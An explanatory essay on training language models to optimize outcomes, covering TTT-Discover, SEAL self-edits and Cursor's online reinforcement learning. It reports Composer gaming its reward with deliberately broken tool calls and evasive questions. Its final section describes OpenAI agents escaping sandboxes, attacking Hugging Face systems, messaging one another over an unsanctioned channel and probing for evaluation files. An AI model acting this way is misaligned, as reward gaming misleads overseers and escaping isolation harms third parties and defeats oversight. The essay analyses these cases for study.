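*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a language model while it works on a single hard problem. In this method, called TTT-Discover, the model writes a solution, usually as a program, and a checker computes a reward from it. The aim is to find one solution that beats the best known one. The trained model doesn't need to be good at anything else, or even at this problem on average.

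A run takes 50 gradient steps. At each step, the software picks eight starting points from the solutions found so far, and the model makes 64 attempts from each, which gives 512 attempts per step and 25,600 per run. The updates change an adapter on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a run costs about $500. TTT-E2E, which only predicts text, takes about 128 gradient steps to read a long prompt. The method that optimizes outcomes therefore takes fewer steps, but it uses far more data in each one.

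Because only the best solution counts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues replaced the expected reward with an objective that favours the highest rewards:

log (average of e^(β*R*))

Its gradient multiplies each attempt's ∇log *p* by e^(β*R*) divided by the average of e^(β*R*), and the researchers subtract 1 from this factor. For example, suppose three attempts earn rewards of 1, 3 and 4. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the average reward, which gives factors of −1.67, +0.33 and +1.33. With β = 2, the new objective gives −0.99, −0.64 and +1.64. It makes the second attempt less likely, even though that attempt was better than average, because a better one exists. The larger β is, the closer the objective comes to counting only the maximum. The software adjusts β during the run because large values make early training unstable and small values stop distinguishing between good solutions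 later on. A penalty also helps keep the model's probabilities close to their original values.

The table shows results for most of the problems.

| Problem | Best human result | Best earlier AI result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality, upper bound (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.50287 |
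| Second autocorrelation inequality, lower bound (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul GPU program on an H100, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | – | 1,161 |
| Fishing-net programming contest, score (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Production-planning contest, score (higher is better) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | – | 0.71 |

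The method set several records, some by tiny margins, but did not set one on the second inequality. It also matched the best known packings of 26 and 32 circles in a square. In a second GPU contest, its programs were not significantly better than the best human entry on any of three test machines.

### How far the world extends

Whether these runs optimize outcomes "in the world" depends on what the checker measures. For the two kinds of inequality and the overlap problem, the reward depends on the bound that follows from a step function. Anyone can recompute that bound, and no event in the world can change it.

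TTT-Discover rewards a GPU program by the inverse of its running time on a real chip. In the discussion of Bostrom's solver, one commenter contrasted a search that scores candidates by real elapsed time with one that scores them by a fixed formula. TTT-Discover's GPU tasks are close to the first kind and its mathematics tasks are close to the second, although a mathematics attempt earns nothing if its code runs for more than ten minutes.

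A program optimized for speed on one chip can also be fast on another. The researchers timed the TriMul programs only on H100 chips during training, yet the best one also took less than half as long as the best human entry on an A100. A reward can also favor methods that the rules allow but that may cause problems in practice. The organizers of the GPU contest praised the winning program but noted that it stores intermediate numbers at low precision. The contest permits this, but it could make the calculation unstable in a full workload.

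In biology, the checker is a less direct measure of what people care about. It splits the molecules measured in a cell sample into two sets, runs the program on one and compares the output with the second. The discovered program contains steps that directly optimize this benchmark's metric. Eric Sun, a professor at MIT who reviewed it, cautioned that better metrics don't always lead to new biological insights. Yuksekgonul and colleagues add a similar disclaimer.

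TTT-Discover optimizes whatever number its checker returns. Its mathematical runs resemble Skalse's optimizer_1 because they solve a formal problem. But the same training code would optimize sales or votes if someone connected it to a checker that measured them, with no change to the gradient step.

### The same search with fixed weights

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed to the TriMul result. They measured the times with their own timer, on which the full method scored 1,203 microseconds.

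| Attempts start from earlier solutions | Weight updates | Best time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
| No | For expected reward | 5,329 |
| No | For the highest rewards | 5,274 |
| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | For expected reward | 1,986 |
| Yes | For the highest rewards | 1,203 |

Each setting has only one best time, so small differences may be noise. But the largest improvement, from 5,352 to 2,061, clearly came from storing good solutions and building on them, without any weight updates. Adding weight updates then let the search beat the human record of 1,371. Every version optimized the same outcome, so a system can optimize outcomes even when its weights are fixed.

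Later work varies which part of the system learns. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) keeps the large model that writes solutions fixed and trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes. *HarnessTTT* (2026) also keeps the solver's weights fixed and trains a separate "proposer", rewarding it for improvements in the best valid solution. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) changes no weights. Its system writes what it has learned from scored attempts into an external memory, and the paper reports beating the published test-time training results on every task it covers.

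Someone who regulated only weight updates would cover some of these systems and miss others that pursue the same goal.

### Rewarding a model for its own next version

The result of an action can be a change in the model itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own training data. Given a passage, the model writes a list of implications, called a self-edit. An inner loop then fine-tunes the model on this text with the ordinary prediction loss. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its score is the reward for the self-edit.

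The inner loop is pure parameter fitting on text the model wrote. The outer loop uses the reward to make useful self-edits more likely. If *s* is a self-edit and *r*(*s*, θ) is the score after a model with weights θ has trained on it, the expected reward and its gradient are

*J*(θ) = Σ_s *p*_θ(*s*) *r*(*s*, θ)

∇*J*(θ) = Σ_s *r*(*s*, θ) ∇*p*_θ(*s*) + Σ_s *p*_θ(*s*) ∇*r*(*s*, θ)

The first sum gives credit for writing notes that lead to a better model, and the second would give credit for having weights that learn well from whatever notes they receive. Zweiger and colleagues can't differentiate the reward, so they treat it as fixed and drop the second sum. In TTT-E2E, by contrast, the outer loop rewards starting weights that learn well and gives no credit for the choice of text, which comes from storage.

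Treating the data as fixed removed the incentive to steer at the ticket site, but SEAL still optimizes outcomes when it treats the reward as fixed, because the term that rewards the model's choices remains. An auditor who finds training code that blocks a gradient therefore has to check which dependence it blocks.

Zweiger and colleagues tested SEAL on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after training on one passage or on 200 passages together.

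| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and implications by the untrained model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and implications by SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

After two rounds of reinforcement learning, the small model wrote slightly more useful notes for itself than GPT-4.1 did. In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters chose how to train on visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, including the learning rate and whether to rotate the examples. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before reinforcement learning. The test used eight puzzles that the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

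The reward covers only questions about the current passage. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, the model gradually forgot earlier passages. SEAL therefore trains the model to produce a successor with a higher test score, not to preserve itself or its abilities. The method is also slow, because scoring one self-edit requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds.

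*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit much more broadly than a list of implications. It counts any executable procedure by which a system intends to make its future version better at a task, including changes to the software around the model. Zweiger and colleagues point out that one model could write the training text for another. The mathematics would be the same, but the writer would earn its reward by changing a different model.

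In SEAL, the model can't change its test, because the questions and reference answers come with the passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a future version could write its own questions, which would allow training on text that comes without any. If the reward also influenced how the model wrote questions, the model could earn a higher score by writing easier ones. Chen and colleagues' survey of self-improvement mainly distinguishes systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator from those that also change the criteria by which they improve.

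### Updating a deployed model on users' reactions

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains models on how its users respond to them. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe this for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next action and offers it as a suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Their simplified example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

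0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the best policy is to make a suggestion only if that chance exceeds 25%. The real reward also takes account of things like the suggestion's length.

The policy gradient requires data from the current model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

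Tab began as a predictor, and one could train it to match what programmers type when they see no suggestion. With the new reward, it also gets credit when a programmer accepts something they would not have written themselves, so training rewards Tab for influencing the action it predicts. The programmer may well want this, since the suggestion could be better than their own idea.

Cursor uses a similar method for Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

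They also describe two ways in which Composer exploited its reward. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, and Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if a real attempt at a hard task succeeds 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, the average reward is −0.6. A broken call adds nothing to the gradient because the example is discarded. If the model makes a real attempt half the time and a broken call the other half, the average gradient for the logit of a real attempt is −0.6 × 0.25 = −0.15. Each training step therefore makes broken calls more common, even though none of them enter the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

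The second exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of attempting a risky edit. Questions are often useful, but nothing in the reward limited them, and Composer made fewer and fewer edits. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits easier to catch than simulated tests do, because people trying to get work done will notice them. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition is hard to meet. An edit that stays in the code may contain a mistake nobody has found. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging them to do harmful things, so even a reward that reflected their reactions perfectly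 would have been bad.

### Isolation as an engineering property

The updates in a test-time training layer cannot access the environment, but the whole system may be able to, depending on where its outputs go. In TTT-Discover, a computer runs code the model has written, so only the restrictions on that computer prevent the code from affecting anything besides the reward.

Such barriers failed at OpenAI in July 2026, during tests of its models' hacking abilities. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the models got around controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were tool-using agents that could write and run code, not test-time training layers, so the incident is no evidence that such layers try to escape. It does show that a claim of "no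 access" can depend on isolation controls working as intended.

OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were not meant to reach the internet. But the sandboxes installed software through an internal service that could reach the internet, and the agents used this service to get out and leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three outside researchers who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, used an unsanctioned channel.

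OpenAI also looked at how the models had learned to behave like this, and found that agents in a training run that contributed to the main model increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. Reinforcement learning then strengthened this behaviour, which OpenAI thinks may have contributed to the incident. This can happen because the policy gradient multiplies the gradient for every action in an attempt by the final reward, so forbidden steps that precede a high score also become more likely.

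During the tests, much of this effort brought the agents no reward. Many already had the answer the grader was looking for, but kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Like the robot that kept its trained action head, an agent may do what earlier training rewarded even when this no longer brings a reward.

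In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, which the July tests had left out.

OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox before the incident, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. Afterwards, OpenAI paused research runs of its most advanced models that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume.
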